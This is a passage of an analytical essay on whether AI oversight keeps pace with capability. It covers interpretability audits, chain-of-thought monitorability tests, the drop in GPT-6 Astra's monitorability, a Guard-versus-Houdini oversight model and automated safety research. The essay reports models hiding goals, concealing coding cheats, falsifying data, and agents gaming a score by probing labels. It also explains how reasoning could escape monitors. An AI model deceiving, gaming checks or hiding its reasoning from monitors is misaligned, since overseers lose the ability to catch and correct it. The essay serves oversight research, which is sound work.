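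Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders includes a small example in which the features that did better on one of the two qualities did worse on the other. Researchers compared ordinary features with features from activations averaged over a whole message. The ordinary features were better for picking a message out of ten, with 95% accuracy against 74%, but an AI judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of the message 77% of the time.

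Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. They trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it scored 0.64. Copying a few words can therefore produce a score in the range Anthropic reported for its finished autoencoders, though Anthropic used a different model. Bazzani and Mossing's standard autoencoder copied little, and its longest verbatim quotation averaged under three tokens.

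They also followed several auditing skills over 500 rounds of training, and all of them improved sharply in the first 100. After that, the reconstruction score kept improving, but the explanations got worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that phrases that help the reconstructor can displace ones that would help an auditor. Another skill, telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, hardly changed after the early rounds, perhaps because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

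Rewarding true claims during a short final phase of training made the explanations substantially more accurate. When the researchers did this throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. Vague claims are less likely to be false, so anyone tracking only the share of false claims would have recorded this change as progress.

Sparse autoencoders had the same problem. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, warns that a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness on practical tasks. In both cases, the metric that researchers can improve most easily is only loosely related to how well the method does its job.

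### Why past audits do not form a trend line

Success in audits is closer to what a developer cares about, but the published results can't be plotted as a single trend. Three in four human teams succeeded in 2025 and 12% to 15% of agent runs succeeded in 2026, which doesn't mean that interpretability got much worse in a year.

The two exercises had little in common except the hidden objective. The successful teams in 2025 had access to the model's training data. Between the two exercises, another Anthropic project replaced the people with AI agents, which could succeed with a sparse autoencoder if the autoencoder's training data included the documents that had planted the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues withheld those documents from their autoencoders. They also used a different agent and changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because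 the old grader had undervalued it. They say their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The agents' search habits also affect the results. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all of the training data, because the second group mostly looked in the wrong part. The first group often searched for "reward model" and found the incriminating documents almost at once, and the autoencoder didn't improve their results.

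Repeating an old audit exactly is difficult too. Human auditors can't do it twice because they know the answer after the first time. The 2026 researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor partly because it had no knowledge of the published exercise. The exercise may well be in the training data of later models, which would then find the objective without any tool.

A consistent test of interpretability tools would need the same target models, the same auditor with the same budget, and the same grader each time. It would also need a control run without the tool to measure the tool's uplift, which is the success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it. Some of the target models should have nothing wrong with them, so that false alarms can be counted, and the answers should stay out of public training data. Keeping the same auditor matters most, because a stronger one can double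 the success rate even if the tool hasn't changed.

### The benchmarks that come closest

AuditBench satisfies more of these conditions than any of the earlier audits. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the same agent 16 attempts at every target with every tool, limited each attempt to 25,000 tokens of the agent's own text, and released the models and the agent. Their results set a low baseline for interpretability as of February 2026. On the targets that were easiest to audit, tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets that had learned their flaw from examples, the tools made almost no difference. When targets were trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. They take this as a sign that a tool's value depends heavily on how the target was trained.

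Some tools worked much better in particular cases than on average. One group of models was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It also succeeded in 15 with a tool that only generated many different openings for the model to continue, so looking inside the model helped but wasn't necessary.

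If someone reran this benchmark with natural language autoencoders and changed nothing else, the difference in uplift would give a first estimate of the rate of progress, but only for one kind of target. AuditBench's main results come from a single base model, and the flaws that auditors look for come from narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used such traces in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word, turned the difference into text, and recovered the word for most of their model organisms. A goal that emerged gradually over a whole training run might not leave such a clear difference.

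Audit results can depend as much on the model being audited as on the tool. In the audits by Wang and colleagues, model organisms that talked more about their planted bias were much easier to catch through conversation alone (correlation 0.79). One interpretability tool revealed less about gender-biased organisms that had kept more of their normal conversational ability. If models with real hidden goals talk normally and don't mention those goals, the average organism is probably too easy a test.

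*Pando* (2026) tries to control for this by using versions of models that explain their behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and comparing each interpretability method with a questioner who has the same budget. When the explanations were truthful, questioning matched or beat every interpretability method. An interpretability tool can therefore look impressive on a model that would have revealed the answer if questioned properly.

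In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues measured uplift on behaviour that nobody had planted. An agent had to predict whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing report that several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, gave no improvement over reading the transcript. This may be the most sobering of the 2026 results because it concerns ordinary models. The test is also demanding, since a tool could accurately report what a model is representing now without helping to predict what it would do under another prompt.

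Any fixed benchmark will also eventually stop being useful, as METR's task set did. Bazzani and Mossing built some of their tests from facts that Qwen3-8B recognises but cannot report when asked, such as an essay writer's native language. Claude Opus 4.8 can report many of these facts, which leaves little for an interpretability tool to reveal. Designers of audit benchmarks could test the same tools on old and new targets before retiring the old ones, so that the two sets of results can be linked. Price statisticians do the same when they update a basket of goods, measuring the old and new baskets in the same period to join the two series. The tools also change quickly. Neuronpedia (2026), a site that hosts interpretability tools, added one called the Jacobian Lens in July 2026, an improved version in October and another kind of lens in November.

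### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Nanda used to think interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards for very powerful AI. He now argues that current lines of research will not provide them for AI far beyond human ability, and that tests of a model's behavior won't either. He gives several reasons, some of them familiar from the results above. The tools miss things, and researchers have no ground truth for measuring how much. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules alongside the parts that researchers can describe neatly, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools cannot read.

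The main difficulty is proving that a model has no plan to deceive. If an auditor finds such a plan, other people can examine and test the evidence. If the auditor finds none, there may be no plan or the auditor may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough to tell which. Researchers could get around this by running only the parts of the model they understand, but a text that explains 60% to 80% of the variation at one layer is far from a replacement for the whole model.

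A summary can make Nanda sound more confident in this research forecast than he is. He does not claim to know what a very large number of AI researchers might discover, and he thinks interpretability is worth funding as one of several layers of protection.

A few months after Amodei's essay on interpretability, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts answered the field's sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand. He also lists improvements to AI models that came from studying their internals, but concedes that he has no success story for safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams doing adversarial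 testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* makes a stronger case for rapid progress. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It argues that researchers can inspect and alter every part of a network as often as they like, which biologists cannot do with a brain, and that methods which improve with more computing power have repeatedly transformed other areas of AI. It also guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, which would leave a lot of room for growth.

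Potts and Goodfire draw different lessons from an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users to an extreme degree. Potts sees the episode as evidence of how little interpretability was contributing, because people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and instructions. Goodfire stresses that OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was off, and argues that good tools for examining the model's internals could have helped them diagnose the problem. Researchers have since used natural language autoencoders to make a similar diagnosis of the unexpected replies in Russian, which supports Goodfire's argument. Nanda had also expected interpretability to be good at this kind of debugging.

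Neither reply deals with the problem of proving a negative. Full access to a network makes experiments easier, but it does not show when an auditor can stop looking. The optimists have a good argument that the tools will improve, perhaps quickly, but Nanda's claim is about whether they will reach a very high standard in time. Results since then fit both positions, because autoencoders can find a motive that earlier tools missed but still miss it in at least 85% of attempts.

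Nanda's later statements differ more in emphasis than in substance. He told the career-advice publisher 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", the simple classifiers that beat sparse autoencoders in his team's tests. He also said he did not think the effort to make AI safe was completely doomed, because confidence in one generation of models might help with the next. According to MATS's profile *Neel Nanda*, he has become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to understand whole models, and more optimistic that practical methods can add a lot of value.

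A forecast depends heavily on what the tool will be used for. Developers can already use these methods to choose which transcripts to examine more closely, because a false lead wastes only some time. To treat a clean result as a reason to release a model, they need to know how often the tool misses a real flaw. The 2026 benchmarks have only begun to measure that, using flaws that researchers planted.

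## Whether monitors keep pace with the models they watch

Researchers develop interpretability tools largely by hand and may have to rework them for each new kind of model. Monitors take much less effort to improve because they are language models, and the training that makes the next model more capable usually makes it a better monitor too. If nothing else mattered, monitoring would improve about as fast as the models it has to check.

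But a monitor also needs evidence of the model's intent. When a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions can look exactly like honest mistakes. Its chain of thought may show the difference if it is written in legible text and accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

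Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that models write down their reasoning because they can do only so much in one step of computation. To solve a harder problem, a model writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step. On hard enough tasks, some of the reasoning therefore has to pass through text that a monitor can read. This could change if models became able to do more in a single step and so needed to write less down, or if they learned to control what the text reveals while still using it to reason.

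### How researchers measure monitorability

The most widely used tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper led by Melody Guan. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. In every test, one model does a task and a second model answers a question about what the first one did. Researchers then compare that answer with the truth.

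In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. A process test uses problems with only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

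The main score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR is the share of real cases that the monitor flags and TNR is the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that catches 80% of real cases with 10% false alarms scores 0.72. Process tests can measure only the first term, because a wrong answer doesn't show which solution the model was attempting.

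*Monitoring Monitorability* reported fairly encouraging results. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, although it used more computing power overall. Weak monitors improved when they had more time to reason, especially if they could read the monitored model's chain of thought. To some extent, then, developers could improve monitorability by using more computing power.

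Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI tested. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites the same OpenAI paper for a less reassuring pattern, in which monitorability often rises early in training and then levels off or falls.

### Problems with the tests

Intervention tests depend on a generous scoring rule. Suppose a model answers B 25% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with it. At least half of the B answers given with the hint must be due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. The rule therefore gives the monitor full marks for sensitivity if it flags any half of those B answers.

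Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how much this can overstate detection. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of the target answer without and with the hint, R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, and s the share of target answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. The monitor's true detection rate for answers the hint caused lies between

max(0, (s + R − 1)/R) and min(1, s/R).

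The standard score uses the upper limit. In the example, R and s are both 0.5, so the monitor gets a perfect score even though it could have caught all or none of the relevant answers. The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. On one task, training a small model to be easier to monitor raised the upper-limit score by 12.45 points but lowered the lower-limit score by 6.22. The two limits are equal when the model would never give the target answer without the hint, so test designers can reduce the problem by hinting at unlikely answers.

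Researchers also have to discard items on which the hint has little effect, which removes most of the test for small models. An August 2026 check of the released code covered three models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the larger DeepSeek-R1. On average, 19% to 24% of items remained on the mathematics exam AIME, 16% to 17% on the science test GPQA, and only 3% to 5% on the MATH problem set. At least 437 of the 500 MATH problems were discarded in all 100 resampled runs. Different items remain for different models, so two models' scores on the same test may come from largely different questions.

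The coding tests label some honest solutions as cheating. They limit a program's length or running time to a level that is supposed to make honest success impossible, so any program that passes counts as cheating. But the limit is scaled down from a reference solution, which is often far from the shortest or fastest one. In one case, the reference solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an honest solution in 93. The model passed all the checks in 9.6% of attempts under the standard length limits and 19.2% under the standard time limits, through a mixture of cheating and real solutions. When only cheating without a reasonable excuse counted, the monitor's score on the length tests rose by about 17 percentage points. The original labels had therefore understated how well monitoring worked, which is the opposite of the error that the scoring rule for hints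 tends to produce.

Outcome-property tests come closest to what a safety team needs because they measure whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour. But if the model behaves well during the test, the monitor has nothing to catch. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, a June 2026 study of a Google model, reports no results on the one public dataset of this kind because it found no misbehaviour to detect. This problem makes the figure a developer most needs, a monitor's error rate on rare, serious misconduct, especially hard to measure.

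### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with earlier models. The tests are imperfect, but most of them showed this decrease.

Most of the difference in monitorability between Astra and the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when Astra reasoned at length. It remained on two tests. In those, the change to the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that looked independent of the change. Astra was easier than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor from actions alone, but generally harder for a monitor that could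 see everything, which is the kind OpenAI uses in production.

Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at working without visible reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured the models' time horizons on mathematics problems they had to answer without written reasoning. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems appeared in its training data. Even so, a model may now leave no written reasoning when it does a task that would take a person several minutes.

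Models' control over their reasoning also increased. OpenAI measures this by giving a model a problem along with an arbitrary rule about its chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. All models have less control over longer chains. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so if misconduct requires extensive reasoning, monitors can probably still read some of it.

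OpenAI does not fully understand why control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of Astra's reasoning, the mistake researchers had warned about most. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to work without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

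If that is right, developers can lose readable reasoning without making any identifiable mistake. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's skill at predicting text correlates with its later ability to reason without writing the steps out. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining may therefore be increasing this ability quickly too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) adds to OpenAI's account of its own models, reporting from pre-release testing that several of the properties monitors rely on are weakening.

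However, silent ability and control are only indirect measures of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the test used. A new architecture also doesn't necessarily make a model harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model, even though it produces text by a different process and its chains of thought were shorter.

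OpenAI defends the release partly by arguing that Astra behaves better. In a simulation with 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But when a model is harder to monitor, fewer flags could mean better behaviour or weaker detection. Better behaviour is the more likely reason for fewer flags on blatant actions, such as deleting a user's data, because a monitor can usually detect these without reading the model's reasoning. The count is much weaker evidence about subtle sabotage.

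OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing methods "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". One candidate is monitoring activations, which would depend on some of the same unfinished interpretability research.

### The ability-gap model

If monitors can read less of a model's reasoning, their success depends more on how capable they are relative to the model. In early experiments, agents had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Detection was more likely with stronger monitors and less likely with stronger agents. When the monitor couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of their time horizons predicted whether the agent would be caught.

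Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model of this kind of contest. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to catch or stop misbehaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Each side has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

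p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, about 91% when it is 400 points ahead, and about 9% when it is 400 points behind. Because the chance depends only on the difference in ratings, a monitor can improve every year and still lose more often if the model it watches improves faster.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To connect them to general ability, Engels and colleagues assume that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between the two sides. If it is steeper for the Houdini, oversight gets harder as both models improve, even if the gap in their general ability stays the same.

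They estimated the slopes by having language models play four games. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's job | Which side gains more from general ability | Calculated success at a 400-point gap |
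|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden enemy | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | Overseer | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. At a 400-point gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. That is a large gap, and a monitor one generation behind the model it watches would probably face a smaller one.

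The calculated rates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer, general ability helps both sides equally, and the game favours the overseer by 400 points when the players are equally able. Checking the final model directly succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. A third step lowers this to 56%, because the extra chance of failure outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. Nesting helps only when the game gives the overseer an advantage at the start. If it favours neither side, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%.

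These percentages are weak evidence about real oversight. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, whereas a model that had acquired a hidden goal in training might behave differently. In Wargames, another language model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so a plan had to be persuasive but didn't have to work. The backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people. Stronger attackers did better in the backdoor game because more of their programs worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect. The steep slope for attackers therefore partly reflects programming skill.

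The researchers also tested only single rounds of oversight. They calculated the nested results by assuming that the straight lines continue and that the steps don't affect each other. In practice, an overseer fooled by one model might then approve a worse one. Real monitors also have advantages that the games leave out, since a model may need to take many suspicious actions to do serious harm, and one flag can prompt a closer investigation. This model of oversight helps show which quantities to measure, but its percentages shouldn't go into a forecast.

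### Training models to be easier to monitor

In Engels and colleagues' model, the outcome of the contest depends only on the two players' skill. Developers can also change how much the watched model reveals, which several 2026 studies suggest is not determined by its ability alone.

Xiong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on different mixtures of problems. Ability rose in most runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and sometimes negative. Training on mathematics alone raised the average monitorability score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04 over the next 500. With a broad mixture of data, the score rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. Adding a final phase of training on following instructions raised the larger model's best score from 0.542 to 0.639.

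Two of their other results are less encouraging. Models were consistently less monitorable on harder problems, where oversight matters most. The gains also came mainly from more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt. The models' answers did not depend more strongly on the written reasoning, so a better score need not mean that the reasoning more accurately shows how the model reached its answer.

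Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to train for monitorability directly. For each prompt, they sampled several chains of thought and outputs. They rewarded a chain of thought when it made its own output more likely than the other chains did on average:

r = (1/|o|) × [log P(o | x, z) − log average P(o | x, zₖ)]

Here x is the prompt, z is the chain of thought, o is the output that followed it and |o| is the output's length in tokens. The average runs over all the chains zₖ sampled for that prompt. The reward is small for reasoning that could have led to any answer and larger for reasoning that shows which answer is coming. A separate penalty discourages the model from giving its words private meanings. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

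They tested it on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, after training the model to reason more briefly, as a developer might do to save money. The brevity training had lowered the model's monitorability. On one science test, the new training recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On a mathematics test, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

A harder case was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to conceal its cheating on coding tasks. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, a large improvement that still left most of it undetected. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning produced chains about as long as those from the new training but raised detection to only 3.9%.

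Fu and colleagues used three other methods to teach models, including one with 4 billion parameters, to describe how hints and other changes to a prompt had affected them. All three generally improved monitorability, even under the stricter lower limit. Such training is the most direct way to raise scores on intervention tests, but a model that learns to report hints might not report a plan to sabotage its developer's work.

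All of these models are well below the frontier, and most are tiny. Leading developers also use far more reinforcement learning than these experiments did. OpenAI is still looking for ways to reverse the changes in Astra, so nobody has yet shown that this kind of training works where it is most needed. Training could also teach a model to write reasoning that looks monitorable while leaving it able to hide things. Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can rule this out, although they found no meaningful increase in control on the one test they report.

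### The condition for keeping pace

Monitoring can keep pace only if the capability gap between the best trusted monitor and the model it watches stays bounded. A monitor is trusted if its developer has good reason to believe it won't help the other model or ignore what it sees. The newest model is usually the most capable monitor available, but its own trustworthiness is in question.

Developers can fall back on an older model as the monitor, as OpenAI did when it used GPT-5.6 Sol in its monitorability tests of Astra. But an older model is not necessarily trustworthy. When the safety organisation Apollo Research gave both models a simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000.

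The gap between a monitor and the model it watches depends on how long the developer takes to establish trust in a new model. If time horizons double every d months and the best trusted monitor is L months behind, the watched model's horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long as the monitor's. A monitor 14 months behind faces a model with four times its horizon if horizons double every seven months, the older pace, and 16 times its horizon if they double every three and a half months, the recent pace. To keep the ratio at four at the recent pace, the developer would have to establish trust in seven months instead of 14. If progress continues to accelerate, the delay has to keep shrinking to hold that ratio, and it depends partly on alignment audits, which may not be getting faster.

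The monitor must also have access to as much information as before. If readable reasoning raises a monitor's chance of success from 50% to 80%, that gain equals about 240 Elo points. A training change that made the reasoning uninformative would erase that gain at once, even if neither model's general ability had changed.

A bounded gap can still be too large, because small risks add up over many releases. If oversight has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly with each generation of models, the chance of avoiding such a failure drops below half after 14 generations. The bound therefore has to be tight enough for the number of generations developers intend to build.

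## Whether AI speeds up oversight research as much as capability research

Some safety researchers hope that AI will do much of the remaining work on oversight tools. The models that bring capability thresholds closer could also speed up work on monitors, interpretability methods and the audits that establish trust in a new model. The ratio between the two speed-ups matters most for a forecast. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, a tool that would have been nine months late arrives three months late. If AI speeds up oversight research less than capability research, a tool that would have been early can arrive late.

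### A forecast for interpretability

One hopeful analysis, posted on a forum for alignment researchers, forecasts with 66% confidence that AI will automate the invention of new kinds of interpretability methods between 2027 and 2030. It assumes that this work requires AI that can handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days. The range of task lengths is wide partly because it is unclear how to convert the months spent on a research paper into the length of one continuous task. If researchers could have done parts of the work in parallel, only the longest part would count.

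Data from 2026 favour the early end of the forecast. METR's recent doubling time of about 106 days is close to the fastest the author considered. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. A 40-hour horizon is 1.3 doublings beyond that, and a 1,000-hour horizon is six. At the recent pace, models would have reached 40 hours around September 2026 and would reach 1,000 hours in early 2028. At 250 days per doubling, the dates would be early 2027 and mid-2030.

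These horizons are for 50% success. Reaching 80% at the same task length would take about seven more months at the recent pace. More importantly, the horizons were measured mostly on automatically graded software tasks, so they may be a poor guide to how well AI can invent a new way to interpret a model.

One proposal is to make interpretability research gradable too. One AI agent studies a model and invents a method for interpreting it. The method runs once on the model, and a second agent then attempts tasks that the first agent never saw, both with and without the results. The first agent's reward depends on how much its method improved the second agent's performance and how much computing power it saved. Because the tasks are new, a method that exploits the quirks of one task receives little reward.

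The argument depends on having tasks whose answers a computer can check. One such task is predicting which of a set of training examples would improve a model the most. Training a copy of the model on each example and comparing the copies gives the right answer. This takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once, however many interpretability methods the agent tries.

Finding the situations in which a model would behave badly does not qualify, because someone has to decide what counts as bad behaviour. If another AI model makes that decision, an agent that optimises hard for that model's approval will learn its biases. Detecting a model that is scheming towards a distant goal is even harder. The scheme may extend much further into the future than the practice tasks, so it is unclear why a method that does well on those tasks would detect it.

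AI agents could also raise a convenient metric, such as the reconstruction score of natural language autoencoders, much faster than people can, but without making the method more useful to auditors.

The author also has fairly modest expectations of success. If AI made progress on the checkable tasks, the author gives a 5% chance that the first plateau would be a complete and usable account of the network, and a 35% chance that it would be a partial account that still explains much of the model's performance. The author gives 25% to a collection of separate tools for separate tasks, which would give people little general insight, 15% to methods that never look inside the model doing better than interpretability, and 20% to everything else. So the forecast of 2027 to 2030 is for automated research, and the author thinks that research is less likely than not to soon produce a general account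 of how a model works.

### How much faster a field can get

Suppose AI can do a share f of a field's work, measured by the time it used to take, and does that share s times as fast. The whole field then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

When AI speeds up only part of a research process, the work it cannot do still takes as long as before and comes to account for most of the total time, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

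In a hypothetical example, AI can do 80% of capability research and 50% of oversight research, and it does that work 10 times as fast. Capability research then speeds up about 3.6 times and oversight research about 1.8 times. Suppose that, at the old pace, an oversight tool needs 12 months of work and its capability threshold is 18 months away. Without AI, the tool would be six months early. With AI, the threshold arrives after 5 months and the tool after 6.6, about a month and a half late. Making the AI faster at the same share of the work would widen the gap between the fields, as the two speed-ups approach 5 and 2.

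The formula keeps the mix of tasks fixed, whereas real researchers do more of the tasks that have come to take less time. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, interpreted this figure using standard economic models that allow for changes in the mix of tasks. Research output need not grow as much as the amount of code, but if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of Kwa's models imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

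AI progress also speeds up less than labour does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that labour must become about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

Experiments also limit progress, and this may favour oversight. Anthropic says safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In Tadepalli's formula, four times the labour gives 2.1 times the software progress. If labour's exponent were 0.8 for oversight research instead of 0.55 (0.8 is again an invented number), the same increase would give three times the progress. Oversight research could then gain more from AI labour than capability research does, if AI can do as large a share of the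 work.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason to doubt that AI speeds up oversight research as much as capability research. Safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. If a change to training raises a model's score on a coding test, the model has probably become better at coding. But a higher score on an honesty test could mean that the model has become more honest or that it has become better at hiding its dishonesty. An AI system that does research by trying hundreds of changes and keeping whatever scores best can't tell which has happened unless the test distinguishes between them.

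### What automated safety researchers have done

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from problems where researchers did find a usable score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

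PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They did much better when people gave each agent a different direction to explore, because otherwise they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

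The agents' methods were less impressive outside the setting where they were developed. The best one carried over to mathematics and coding problems, but another strong method failed on coding. The experiment had also used only small models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they did not get good enough predictions from the larger model, so a better attempt might succeed.

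The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues patched some of these loopholes, and the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

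In a larger follow-up, Anthropic had Claude reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. Claude searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. On deception, it averaged 85%, compared with 20% for the methods of six experienced safety researchers. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, so Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

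Anthropic's experiment shows that AI can quickly fix problems that existing tests detect, but an oversight tool has to find the problems those tests miss. A model that recognised the deception benchmarks as tests could score well on them for the wrong reason, and the unseen benchmarks might not reveal this. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to cover, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

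Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Oversight research is largely evaluation design, and models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Designing a good evaluation takes judgement about what questions matter, which researchers often call research taste. Two 2026 benchmarks measured different parts of this judgement, and their results were quite different.

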